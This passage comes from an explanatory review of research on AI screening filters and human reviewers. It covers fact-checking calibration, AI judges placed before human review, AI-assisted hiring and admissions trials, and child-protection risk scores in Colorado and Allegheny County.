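Confident scores also reduced effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the score was 1 than when it was 0.5. Some of that difference could be because the statements scored 1 were easier, but participants who saw scores were also faster than those who didn't, by about seven seconds when the score was above 0.75, four when it was below 0.25, and one when it was in between.

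The drop in effort did little damage overall and was smaller than the drop of nearly 40% in an experiment with recruiters that the paper cites. But where the AI was confident that a statement was false, the quality of people's own information fell enough that relying on it alone would have lowered their accuracy by an estimated 2.7 points. Elsewhere there was no clear loss. The estimate is imprecise, but it concerns statements with very low scores, which are the ones a screening filter would reject.

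### What a better AI changes

Researchers can use the same *V* to predict what happens when the AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly when it could search the web. According to the paper's estimates, the best policy with this model would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o on the same sample, and would be right 86.7% of the time. People would have to check about 40 statements for each extra correct answer, twice as many as with GPT-4o.

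If people saw Sol's scores but still made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Always requiring a person to make the final decision would then cause more errors than it prevented, at least with reviewers as overconfident as these. But nobody has tested this forecast on people, and it assumes that they would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's.

### When it is safe to automate confident cases

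The argument for automation is that an AI should decide the cases where it is right more often than a person who sees its score. The comparison is easy in the experiment because its designers had calibrated scores, known answers, equal penalties for both kinds of error and a stable supply of statements. Most organisations with a screening filter lack at least one of these.

Calibration took a lot of data. Agarwal and colleagues used a database of nearly 42,000 labelled statements, sorting GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. The way they obtained the scores also mattered. When they asked GPT-4o to state a probability in words, its accuracy was only 67.5%, barely better than calling every statement true.

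Scores can also be calibrated on average but unhelpful where they matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) analysed 24 quiz matches in which experts teamed up with AI agents. When the experts and the AI disagreed, the models' reported confidence was little better than chance. Automation changes the outcome only in those cases, because otherwise the person would have given the same answer.

A contest like Solve's has no known answers, and even those in the fact-checking study were imperfect. The team examined 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the same proportion holds for all of Sol's apparent errors, its real error rate is about 5% rather than 13.6%, though with only 20 cases it could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. The paper may therefore overstate how much work is left for people.

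The assumption that both kinds of error are equally harmful is easier to drop. Suppose a false rejection does four times as much harm as a false acceptance. A case with a 25% chance of being good then has an expected harm of 1 if the AI rejects it and 0.75 if the AI accepts it, so even an AI acting alone should accept it. But the experiment's best policy would reject it without human review. The method can handle unequal harms if the designer measures the harm from people's errors instead of counting the errors, but the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69 would no longer apply.

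Measurements of both the filter's and the reviewers' accuracy can become outdated as applicants learn what the filter rewards, the mix of cases changes, and reviewers come and go. Between July and September 2024, accuracy among people who saw exact scores fell by 1.2 points, although the task was nearly the same. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the scores as conditions slowly change, but this requires new cases with known answers.

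Because of selective labels, an organisation that never checks its rejected cases can't tell whether the share of good cases among those with low scores has changed. Suppose a fifth of the cases that score 0.2 used to be good, and the share rises to two fifths. On the experiment's estimates, people should take over these cases once the share passes a third, but the organisation's records wouldn't show the change. The organisation would also stop learning how well people judge such cases, because no person would see them.

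An audit sample can measure the accuracy of both the AI and people, as long as someone can establish the right answer. Auditing about 70 rejected cases with scores near 0.2 would give an 80% chance of noticing that the share of good cases had risen from 20% to 33%. Here too, the auditors should not see the scores.

### An AI judge in front of human reviewers

Many organisations require a person to approve AI work before it goes out, and some have a second AI screen it first. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model this as a network of queues with three pools of capacity. AI workers produce drafts, AI judges screen some or all of them, and human reviewers check the drafts that the judges pass or don't screen. Rejected drafts go back to the workers, and the aim is to complete as many tasks as possible.

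When a judge rejects a good draft, a worker has to redo it and has less time for new tasks. If a judge accepts a bad draft, a reviewer still has to catch it, so the screening saves no human time. Whether judges are worth using therefore depends on their accuracy and on whether workers or reviewers are in shorter supply.

In one of Lin and Zhang's examples, 30% of drafts are bad, and the judge rejects 10% of good drafts and accepts 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, the judge passes 63 good and 6 bad ones. Reviewers then read 110 drafts for every 100 completed tasks, compared with 143 without the judge, but workers produce 159 drafts instead of 143.

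Suppose the workers can produce 100 drafts an hour, the judges can screen 90 and each reviewer can read 10. The model then gives these results:

| Reviewers | Completed per hour with no judging | Completed per hour with as much judging as possible | Best number of drafts to judge | Completed per hour at the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 46 | All 72 | 46 |
| 7 | 49 | 62 | 90 of 98 | 62 |
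| 8 | 56 | 64 | 65 of 100 | 65 |
| 10 | 70 | 64 | None | 70 |

With five reviewers, human time is so scarce that every draft should go through the judge. With seven, the judges are at full capacity, and the drafts they can't take go straight to the reviewers. With eight, the workers can't produce any more drafts, so it is better to leave some judging capacity idle than to lose good drafts to unnecessary rework. With ten, the reviewers can read every draft, and a judge would only hinder the process.

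The judge's strictness also matters. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge, which rejects 15% of good drafts and accepts 10% of bad ones, with a lenient judge, which rejects 5% and accepts 40%. About 95% of the drafts the strict judge passes are good, against 85% for the lenient one, so the strict judge is more useful when reviewers are scarce. But 28% of the drafts it rejects are also good, against 16% for the lenient judge, so it does more harm when workers are scarce.

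In the model, reviewers never make mistakes. In practice, they may check less carefully once a judge has approved a draft, but some loss of care is tolerable. If reviewers miss 10% of bad drafts when there is no judge, they release 3 bad drafts for every 70 good ones. With the judge, so few bad drafts reach them that they could miss 45% without releasing a larger share of bad work. However, as with face recognition, the errors that remain after screening are probably harder to spot, which would use up some of this margin.

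*Queue & AI* (2026) models what happens when reviewers miss errors that come back later as extra work. AI assistance then takes less human time on average, but a few tasks take far more. The AI is worth using only if the time for review plus the expected time for later repairs is less than the time to do the task by hand. If a task takes 30 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to review, and a missed error takes four hours to fix, the AI saves time only if fewer than about one in ten drafts goes out with an error.

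Lin and Zhang also assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Under that assumption, a false rejection does fairly little harm, because the task soon gets another try. But if the judge tends to reject a certain kind of good draft, the task may be retried repeatedly without a person seeing it. And a job applicant or a patient usually can't be sent back for another attempt.

However, letting some drafts bypass the judge has a benefit missing from the model. These drafts are a random sample under Lin and Zhang's policy, so reviewers can see what unscreened work is like. In the example, they would find that 70% of it is good. They would also approve 63 out of every 100 drafts sent to the judge, so the organisation could work out, without opening any rejected drafts, that the judge must be rejecting about 7 good ones.

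With five reviewers, the policy that completes the most tasks sends every draft through the judge, which loses this information. Letting a random 5% of drafts skip the judge would reduce the 46 tasks completed each hour by less than one, and would give reviewers about 140 unscreened drafts in a 40-hour week.

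## Hiring and admissions: the applicants nobody reads

Job applicants rarely get a second try, and one vacancy can attract thousands of them. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34,493 people applied for a junior software job advertised by the recruitment platform micro1. Reading each application for one minute would have taken a recruiter 575 hours, more than three months of full-time work. AI has also made applying easier. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, one participant complains about having to scan more and more irrelevant applications.

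It is unclear how many employers let software reject people outright. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies did so. The survey came from Resume Builder, which offers résumé-writing tools and may gain customers when applicants worry about software. Aka and colleagues cite an older estimate that more than 90% of employers use some form of AI in hiring, but that reveals little about who makes the decisions. Even a process that sends every application to a person can leave most of them unread, as micro1's did.

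### Adding an interview with an AI

Aka and colleagues randomly split the 34,493 applicants into two groups. For the first group, recruiters saw each person's résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. The platform invited everyone in the second group to a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI, and recruiters also saw the AI's ratings of the applicants' skills. Each group's recruiters shortlisted 35 people for a final interview with a hiring manager who did not know which group they came from.

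Of the candidates shortlisted with the AI's help, 54% passed the final interview, compared with 34% of the others. The gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 12, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to more than 40 points. To avoid differences in who completed the AI interview, a second experiment included only people who had completed it and varied whether recruiters saw the results. The pass rate was 46% when recruiters saw them and 29% when they didn't, a gap of 17.5 points with a standard error of 8.5. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that the interviews helped, though two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1 and nobody measured how well the candidates later did their jobs.

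The second experiment also suggests that ordinary résumé screening turns away good people. Recruiters who saw the AI's report chose candidates whose keyword scores averaged 5.5 points lower, but about 48% of these candidates had at least mid-level ratings on every skill tested, compared with 23% of those chosen without the report. Evidently, many people who could pass the final interview had unremarkable résumés.

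Only a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview in the first experiment completed it. The other 19,133 applications still went to the recruiter, who was free to choose any of them but in practice did not consider them. Their keyword scores were only 1.4 points lower than those of people who completed the interview, and education, experience and the other recorded characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Many of them may have been strong candidates, but none reached the final interview, so the experiment cannot show how many were.

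Aka and colleagues think completing the interview was partly a sign of motivation. Five months later, 22% of applicants who had completed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. Passing the AI interview made little difference, as 23% of those who passed and 21% of those who failed listed a new job. This is only a rough check, because the LinkedIn sample favoured applicants with high keyword scores and a new job isn't necessarily a good one.

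An outside software developer also rated the skills shown in 60 of the AI interviews and agreed with the AI on 96% of 180 ratings. In all seven disagreements the AI gave the higher rating, so there was no sign that it overlooked skills people had demonstrated. But the developer worked from the same transcripts and so could not have spotted someone who knew the subject but answered badly when talking to a machine.

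Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a larger trial with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, except for a third group who could choose. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), they were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days.

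Because starts and retention rose by about the same proportion, the extra recruits seem to have stayed about as often as the others. Applicants were assigned to the groups at random, so recruiters must have turned down similar people among those interviewed by humans. Some of those rejections were probably mistakes, at least if lasting a month is a fair test. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, so the AI did not save attention at every stage.

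### A more generous filter in Ghana

A non-profit organisation in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools has tested what happens when its screening filter rejects fewer people. Staff normally grade six short essays from each applicant, and anyone who scores at least 18 out of 30 can attend an assessment day. Different staff then decide on offers without knowing the essay grades. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, randomly assigned 697 applicants to have their essays graded by people, by people who could see GPT-4's grades, or by GPT-4 alone.

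| Who set the grades | Passed the essay stage | Attended the assessment day | Received an offer | Took the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 59% | 28% | 21% | 15% |
| People who saw GPT-4's grades | 65% | 33% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-4 alone | 89% | 47% | 38% | 26% |

The figures in the lower two rows adjust for differences between the groups. GPT-4 passed 30 more applicants out of every 100 than people did, but those it passed were more likely to earn an offer (43% compared with 35%). The usual process had therefore been rejecting a lot of suitable teachers. Unlike most employers, this organisation could find that out, because it let many applicants whom its staff would have rejected show what they could do.

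Some of the improvement came from more lenient grading. GPT-4 gave a higher grade than the human reader on 56% of essays and a lower one on only 8%, so the organisation could have found some of the same teachers by lowering its pass mark. But GPT-4 also ranked applicants better. Among roughly the top 50 in each group, 49% of GPT-4's choices received offers, compared with 32% of the human readers' choices. The human readers' top ten did barely better than their top 50. Screening this leniently requires room at the next stage, which the organisation had partly because many people it invites never attend.

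Showing GPT-4's grades to the human readers brought no clear improvement. Readers had to enter their own grade first and could then revise it, which is close to what the screeners in the MIT Solve experiment had asked for. When the two grades differed, the reader's final grade still differed from GPT-4's 81% of the time. Readers changed their grade in 62% of cases where GPT-4's was lower, but in only 23% of cases where it was higher, which is where its advice could have prevented false rejections. Readers also took 13% to 17% longer per essay.

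Some of this resistance was a reaction to AI in the essays. About 60% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that a detection tool attributed to a language model. The grading rules did not penalise this, but readers became harsher on such essays as they read more of them, and they overrode GPT-4's grades for them more often. The readers may have been right that these applicants had made less effort, but their grades predicted how applicants would do in person less accurately than GPT-4's did.

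### Following applicants' careers

Another way to look for missed talent is to see how applicants do elsewhere. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. A year later, they looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found outcomes for 835 of the people interviewed. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was.

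The outcomes came from other employers, so this comparison includes people the recruiters would have rejected and largely avoids the selective labels problem. Avery and colleagues also found plausible reasons why the recruiters predicted less well. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and they tended to score later answers much like the first one. The share of women on the AI's shortlists would have been over 10 percentage points higher, and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities over 7 points higher.

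However, most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool. If some of the applicants later applied to those companies, the tool's scores could have helped determine the careers they appear to predict. An applicant whom the tool underrates would then do badly at all of them for the same mistaken reason, and the career data would make the mistake look correct. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would be useful to repeat the comparison with outcomes the tool could not have influenced, such as job performance among people hired without it.

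The recorded interviews also drove many applicants away. Asking for one reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points, from about 85% to 40%, while asking for a live online interview reduced it by 17 points. The recorded format put off many of the most qualified applicants, and women were 5 points less likely than men to complete it. A separate survey experiment suggested that people saw the process as less fair and expected more competition.

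Suppose 100 strong candidates apply and drop out at the average rates. A screening method with no interview would find about 42 of them if it recognised half of those who stayed. A method that requires a recorded interview would find only 36, even if it recognised 90% of those who completed one. An employer with one vacancy may not mind, since either number is plenty, but a more accurate score doesn't help the strong candidates who gave up.

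### Interviewing people to learn about them

A filter trained on past hires tends to keep choosing people who resemble them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) proposes giving some interviews to applicants the employer knows less about. It treats hiring as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try another to learn more about it. An employer likewise has to balance choosing people with proven backgrounds against finding out whether others would do just as well.

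The method, called an upper confidence bound, adds an exploration bonus to each applicant's predicted chance of success, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is less certain. Suppose an employer has interviewed 300 people with one kind of background and hired 36 of them, or 12%. It has interviewed only ten people with another background and hired one, or 10%. An ordinary filter would rank the first group higher. The standard error is about 2 points for the first group and 9 for the second. If the bonus equals one standard error, the first group scores about 14% and the second about 19%, so the next interview goes to someone from the second group.

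The bonus shrinks as the employer learns more about the second group. If it interviews another 100 people from that group and hires only five, their predicted chance falls to about 5% and their score to 8%, and the filter selects from the first group again. If it hires 20 of them, the score rises to about 23% and they keep getting interviews. Without the bonus, the employer would never have found out how many it would hire. But some interviews go to people who are less likely to succeed, which is hard to justify to a manager who needs to fill one post this month.

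Li and colleagues tested the idea on records from a Fortune 500 company that rejected 95% of applicants for professional jobs based on their résumés alone. They measured quality by whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The simulated algorithm chose better candidates by this measure than the company's recruiters had, and the group it chose was more diverse. In an extension, they found that algorithms with an exploration bonus were also better at detecting simulated changes in applicant quality over time.

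Such a comparison has to estimate how people would have done in interviews they never had, and economists usually do this in one of two ways. One is to give more weight to interviewed applicants whose records resemble those of the people the algorithm would have chosen. This works if recruiters based their choices only on information in the records. If they also noticed something the data leave out, such as an impressive cover letter, the people they interviewed will be better than the people they passed over, and the estimate will be too high.

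The other method compares strict and lenient recruiters who are randomly assigned similar groups of applicants. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants each, a strict recruiter interviews 50 and the company hires six, while a lenient one interviews 80 and the company hires nine. The 30 extra interviews led to three extra hires, so applicants at the margin are hired 10% of the time. Researchers can then check whether marginal applicants with high algorithm scores are hired more often than those with low scores. This method depends less on complete records, but it provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient recruiter would reject.

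### When recruiters follow the advice

Better predictions help only if the people making decisions use them well. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated review of 420 papers, finds that people with AI perform better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a more accurate AI can make recruiters less careful and their decisions worse.

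Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each one had a right answer. Recruiters got either no AI advice or advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or essentially all of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before judging the 32 that counted.

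| AI advice | Correct interview decisions | Score out of 10, including confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Essentially perfect | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

The evidence that better AI made recruiters worse is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups was only about one point and could easily be chance. The gap was clearer on the pre-registered 10-point score, which gives more credit for being confidently right, but its statistical significance was still borderline. The recruiters with the better AI also spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the worse AI spent ten seconds longer.

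A bigger problem in the table is that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying it. Even recruiters who knew the advice was almost always correct rejected it about 15% of the time. On these numbers, an employer with an 85% accurate AI would do better to let it decide than to give recruiters a less accurate AI to keep them alert, as Dell'Acqua suggests employers may want to do. Human involvement would make more sense if recruiters knew something important that the AI didn't, but they probably didn't with these short, standardised applications.

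Wilson and colleagues found much stronger deference in an online experiment with 528 people. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white and two were from one other racial group, all four equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Without advice, people chose more white than non-white candidates about half the time for high-status jobs. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, they did so 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, they chose more non-white than white candidates 91% of the time.

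Participants followed the AI in at least 81% of disagreements, calculated as for the Solve experiment, where most results were around half. This is partly because the candidates were equally good and participants had to favour one group or the other, so they lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. Each choice was defensible on its own, but together the choices reproduced almost all of the AI's bias. Even participants who rated the AI's advice as poor followed it to a considerable extent. The participants were not professionals and nobody's job was at stake, but the result still matters because real recruiters often choose between candidates who are hard to tell apart.

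*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that showing admissions officers a higher score improved an applicant's chance of admission at a selective American university. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that predicted applicants' chances of admission and scored each applicant from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Applicants were an estimated 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, with a standard error of 0.33.

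This is encouraging, but few applicants were admitted. Among those whose two scores differed, about 4% got in when officers saw the lower score, so the data are consistent with the higher score making no difference or with it raising an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The two scores were also usually only a point or two apart, and officers always saw one of them, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with no score or with a "reject" label.

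The university also never used the scores as cut-offs. Officers could use them to decide what to read first, but they still had the essays and recommendation letters and made their own decisions. Wilson's participants had a few minutes, little to distinguish the candidates, and explicit recommendations. These conditions probably explain the difference in results as much as expertise does, since Dell'Acqua's professionals and the readers in Ghana also often departed from AI advice, and both groups would have made better decisions if they had followed it more.

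### A second look at rejected applicants

An employer that can't read every rejected application can still review those more likely to have been rejected by mistake, such as the ones just below the pass mark. In Ghana, two people who graded the same essay gave it the same grade only 44% of the time, so someone who scored 17 could easily have scored 18 with another reader. GPT-4 was more consistent and gave an essay the same grade about 80% of the time when it graded it again, but a second reading by the same model will also repeat many of its mistakes.

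The second look is therefore better if it brings new information. An employer that screens by keywords could interview some people with weak résumés and strong results on a skills test. An employer that uses recorded interviews could offer live ones to promising applicants who dropped out, since Avery and colleagues found that the live format put off far fewer people. An exploration bonus would direct some of the interviews to unusual applicants, whose scores are the least certain but may not be near the pass mark.

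Suppose 2% of the applicants in a rejected pile are suitable. An employer that reads 100 of their applications at random would find about two suitable people. If a skills test picks out a group in which 10% are suitable, reading 100 applications from that group would find about ten. The targeted search is therefore a better use of the same hours if the employer mainly wants to find good people. But the 10% figure doesn't apply to the whole pile, so the employer would need a random audit sample to estimate the overall rate of false rejections.

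Individual applicants can seldom show that a rejection was a mistake. In micro1's first experiment, recruiters shortlisted 35 of the 8,957 applicants who went through ordinary screening, or about one in 256. At that rate, an applicant 20 times as likely as average to be shortlisted would still be rejected 92% of the time. A strong applicant's rejection is therefore weak evidence that software made an error. To find out more, the applicant would need the employer's records of who opened the file, what score it received and how similar applicants fared.

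Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of software to make decisions that significantly affect people without real human involvement. Where the law allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. The rule may therefore still apply to an employer whose recruiter merely approves the software's rejections. The United States has no general federal right of this kind. Even in Europe, applicants have to ask for human intervention, and those who don't know that software screened them, or who abandoned an AI interview halfway, are unlikely to ask.

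## Child protection hotlines: a risk score that people may overrule

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children, and they can't visit every home. Unlike rejected job applicants, who know that they applied, a family often never learns that an agency received a report about them and turned it away, and a mistreated child is in no position to complain.

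*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studies how a large county in Colorado makes this choice. Teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings. They review each caller's account and the family's records, then have to agree on whether to send an investigator. About three quarters of these discussions take less than 15 minutes. The teams investigate roughly 30% of reports. They offer some of the other families voluntary help, but most hear nothing.

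An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger. Such failures may well be common. In Californian records that Grimon and Mills analysed, most children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had already appeared in a report that nobody investigated. Some of these children may have been safe at the time of the earlier report, so this proportion doesn't measure how often reports are wrongly rejected.

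### What the score leaves out

The county's tool predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built it from about 500,000 records of reported children. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20. The predicted chance of removal is under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it didn't, the tool ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

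Most of the model's predictive power comes from the family's past dealings with child protection. The model doesn't use the new report, because the text of incoming calls never reaches the servers that produce the scores. Only the workers know what the caller said, and sometimes that alone determines whether they investigate. State law requires an investigation if a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may score 20, but the team should not investigate if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

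The workers could already look up nearly all the records behind the score, so the tool mostly saved them the trouble of adding up a long history. FREOPP, an American think tank, argues that such models are useful for this because several minor reports and emergency room visits can look much more worrying together than separately. The Colorado tool did not explain its scores, so it could not have swayed anyone with written reasons, whereas GPT-4 did in the MIT Solve experiment.

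### The Colorado trial

Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to a group whose scores the teams could see or a control group whose scores stayed hidden. The sample was 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Workers didn't have to open the tool or follow it, but they wrote down the score in 73% of cases where they could see it, so they consulted it at least that often.

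Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after each report. This largely avoids the selective labels problem, because hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The table shows the main results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome per 1,000 children | Without the tool | Change with the tool | 95% interval |
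|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 543 | −69 | −153 to +15 |
| Injury admissions | 166 | −34 | −71 to +3 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −34 | −69 to +1 |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code | 12 | −2 | −9 to +5 |
| Children in the worst 1% for overall harm | 15 | −9 | −15 to −3 |

Injury admissions fell by 21%, but the interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. In their January 2025 draft, Grimon and Mills put the fall at 29%. Another of their early abstracts also gives 29%, for the same number of children, so a change in sample size doesn't explain the revision.

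An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.099. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them or the comparison of the worst 1%. Still, all six outcomes moved in the right direction, and the total number of hospital visits barely changed, so families don't seem to have simply avoided hospitals. The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool protected some children, but weak evidence about how many.

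The teams did not achieve this by investigating more. The estimated difference in investigation rates was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points.

### Where the attention went

The share of children that teams investigated hardly varied with the score, with or without the tool, so a shift toward the highest-scoring children isn't the explanation. This is less surprising given that many high-scoring families already had an open case. Investigators had visited 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, and another visit might have added little.

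The teams seem instead to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Among children they decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when they had the tool, with an interval from 0.125 lower to 0.005 higher. The groups were random and the agency did nothing to protect most of these children, so the most likely explanation is that the tool led teams to investigate some children in real danger whom they would otherwise have rejected. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited after a team had used the tool, compared with 6% otherwise. Investigators did not normally see the scores, so the difference probably reflects which children the teams sent them to visit.

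Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, they could give more attention to the new allegation and how it compared with that history. They looked for signs of this in the notes that teams typed during their discussions. They used a statistical model to sort the notes into 131 topics and then predict from the topics whether the team had the tool. The predictions scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so any change in the discussions was subtle.

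The researchers then counted words that fitted their explanation. Teams with the tool were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, from a base of 59%, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", from a base of 65%. Both intervals run from about zero to eight points. The increase in time words fits the idea that workers were weighing the present against the past, but the list also includes several words that refer only to history. Nobody measured how long workers spent looking up records. Discussions were about as long as before, so if the tool saved time there, the teams used it for something else.

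The pattern of benefits is better support for the explanation. The tool reduced harm almost entirely in complicated cases, which the researchers identified in three ways:

| Sign of a complicated case | Share of children | Change in harm index, complicated cases | Change in harm index, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes expressed uncertainty | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Discussion lasted at least 15 minutes | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
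| Recent hospital visit of a worrying kind | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Part of the contrast arises because children in simpler cases came to less harm anyway, so there was less to prevent. The trial also doesn't show how much the number itself mattered, since any visible score might have reminded a team to think about the family's history.

### Children with low scores

There is no sign that low scores generally led teams to dismiss serious new allegations. Teams with the tool were, if anything, slightly more likely to open an investigation for low-scoring children who were not Black, by 3 percentage points with a margin of error of 5.

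Without the tool, teams investigated about 69% of low-scoring Black children and 27% of other low-scoring children. With it, they investigated about 32% and 30%. The gap shrank by 40 percentage points, though the confidence interval runs from 5 to 75. (The paper's text gives the original gap as 60 points, but its regression gives 43.) In Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis, which uses the full range of scores instead of splitting it at the median, the gap shrank by 23 points, which could easily be due to chance.

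If those extra investigations had been protecting children, ending them would have done harm. Grimon and Mills detected no such harm, but they had little chance of detecting it, because only 170 children in the trial were Black and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. If one in 25 children would have come to serious harm with an investigation and two in 25 without one, a study of this size would be very unlikely to detect the difference.

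The estimates for all 170 Black children are also very imprecise. Relative to other children, their harm index changed by −0.23 when teams had the tool, with an interval from −0.97 to +0.51. The upper end is as large as the difference in harm between children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial and those it didn't. So the trial gives some evidence that the tool reduced excessive investigation of Black families, but almost none about whether that reduction was safe.

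### Would the score do better alone?

State law ruled out a trial in which the score alone determined whom to investigate. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in the control group if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Hospital records show the outcome for children whose treatment would have been the same under this rule as under the team's decision. For children whom only the team chose to investigate, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. For children who would have been investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of values for the benefit of an investigation, each time assuming that every child would benefit equally.

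These assumptions strongly favor the rule. The teams' choices had little to do with the score, so the two lists would overlap only slightly. If they were unrelated, two lists of 300 names drawn from the same 1,000 children would share only 90. The rule would add investigations for 210 children and remove them for 210 others. The calculation includes any benefit to the first group but leaves out any harm to the second.

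Even so, teams with the tool did slightly better than the rule unless investigations have implausibly large benefits. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't prove the suggestion in the paper's abstract that people with the tool beat the score alone. But the comparison favoured the rule, so even a tie is a reason not to automate. The fact-checking experiment supported automating confident cases, but people there had no information comparable to the caller's account, which the hotline software could not access.

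A milder option is to require an investigation for the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and weren't investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the tool, compared with 0.1 when they did. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped teams who couldn't see the scores, but teams who could see them had apparently already found most of the children in danger.

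The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, without a larger estimated reduction in harm for them.

### Allegheny County's defaults

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, puts more pressure on its staff to follow the score. It introduced a similar tool in 2016 for reports of neglect. When the score is above 17 and the report includes a child of 16 or younger, staff investigate by default and need a supervisor's approval not to. The county later added a recommendation to reject some low-scoring reports with no young children, but staff can investigate those without asking anyone. Staff can therefore overrule the software more easily to investigate a family than to reject a report, which makes sense if false rejections are the worse error.

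Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared nearly 80,000 neglect reports from before and after the change. Staff had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child, and this gap shrank by 3.3 points (interval 1.9 to 4.7). Among reports with the highest scores, it shrank from about 9 points to 3. This is probably because staff began to investigate more high-risk white families. In Colorado, the gap narrowed because teams investigated fewer low-risk Black families, so two tools can have similar effects on a disparity by changing different decisions.

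Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted apparent false rejections, meaning cases in which staff turned away a report and the agency removed a child from the home within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. The improvement occurred among high-scoring reports. Apparently needless investigations became less common among families with low and medium scores. Among families with high scores, they became more common if "needless" means that no removal followed, but less common if it means that the investigator confirmed no allegation.

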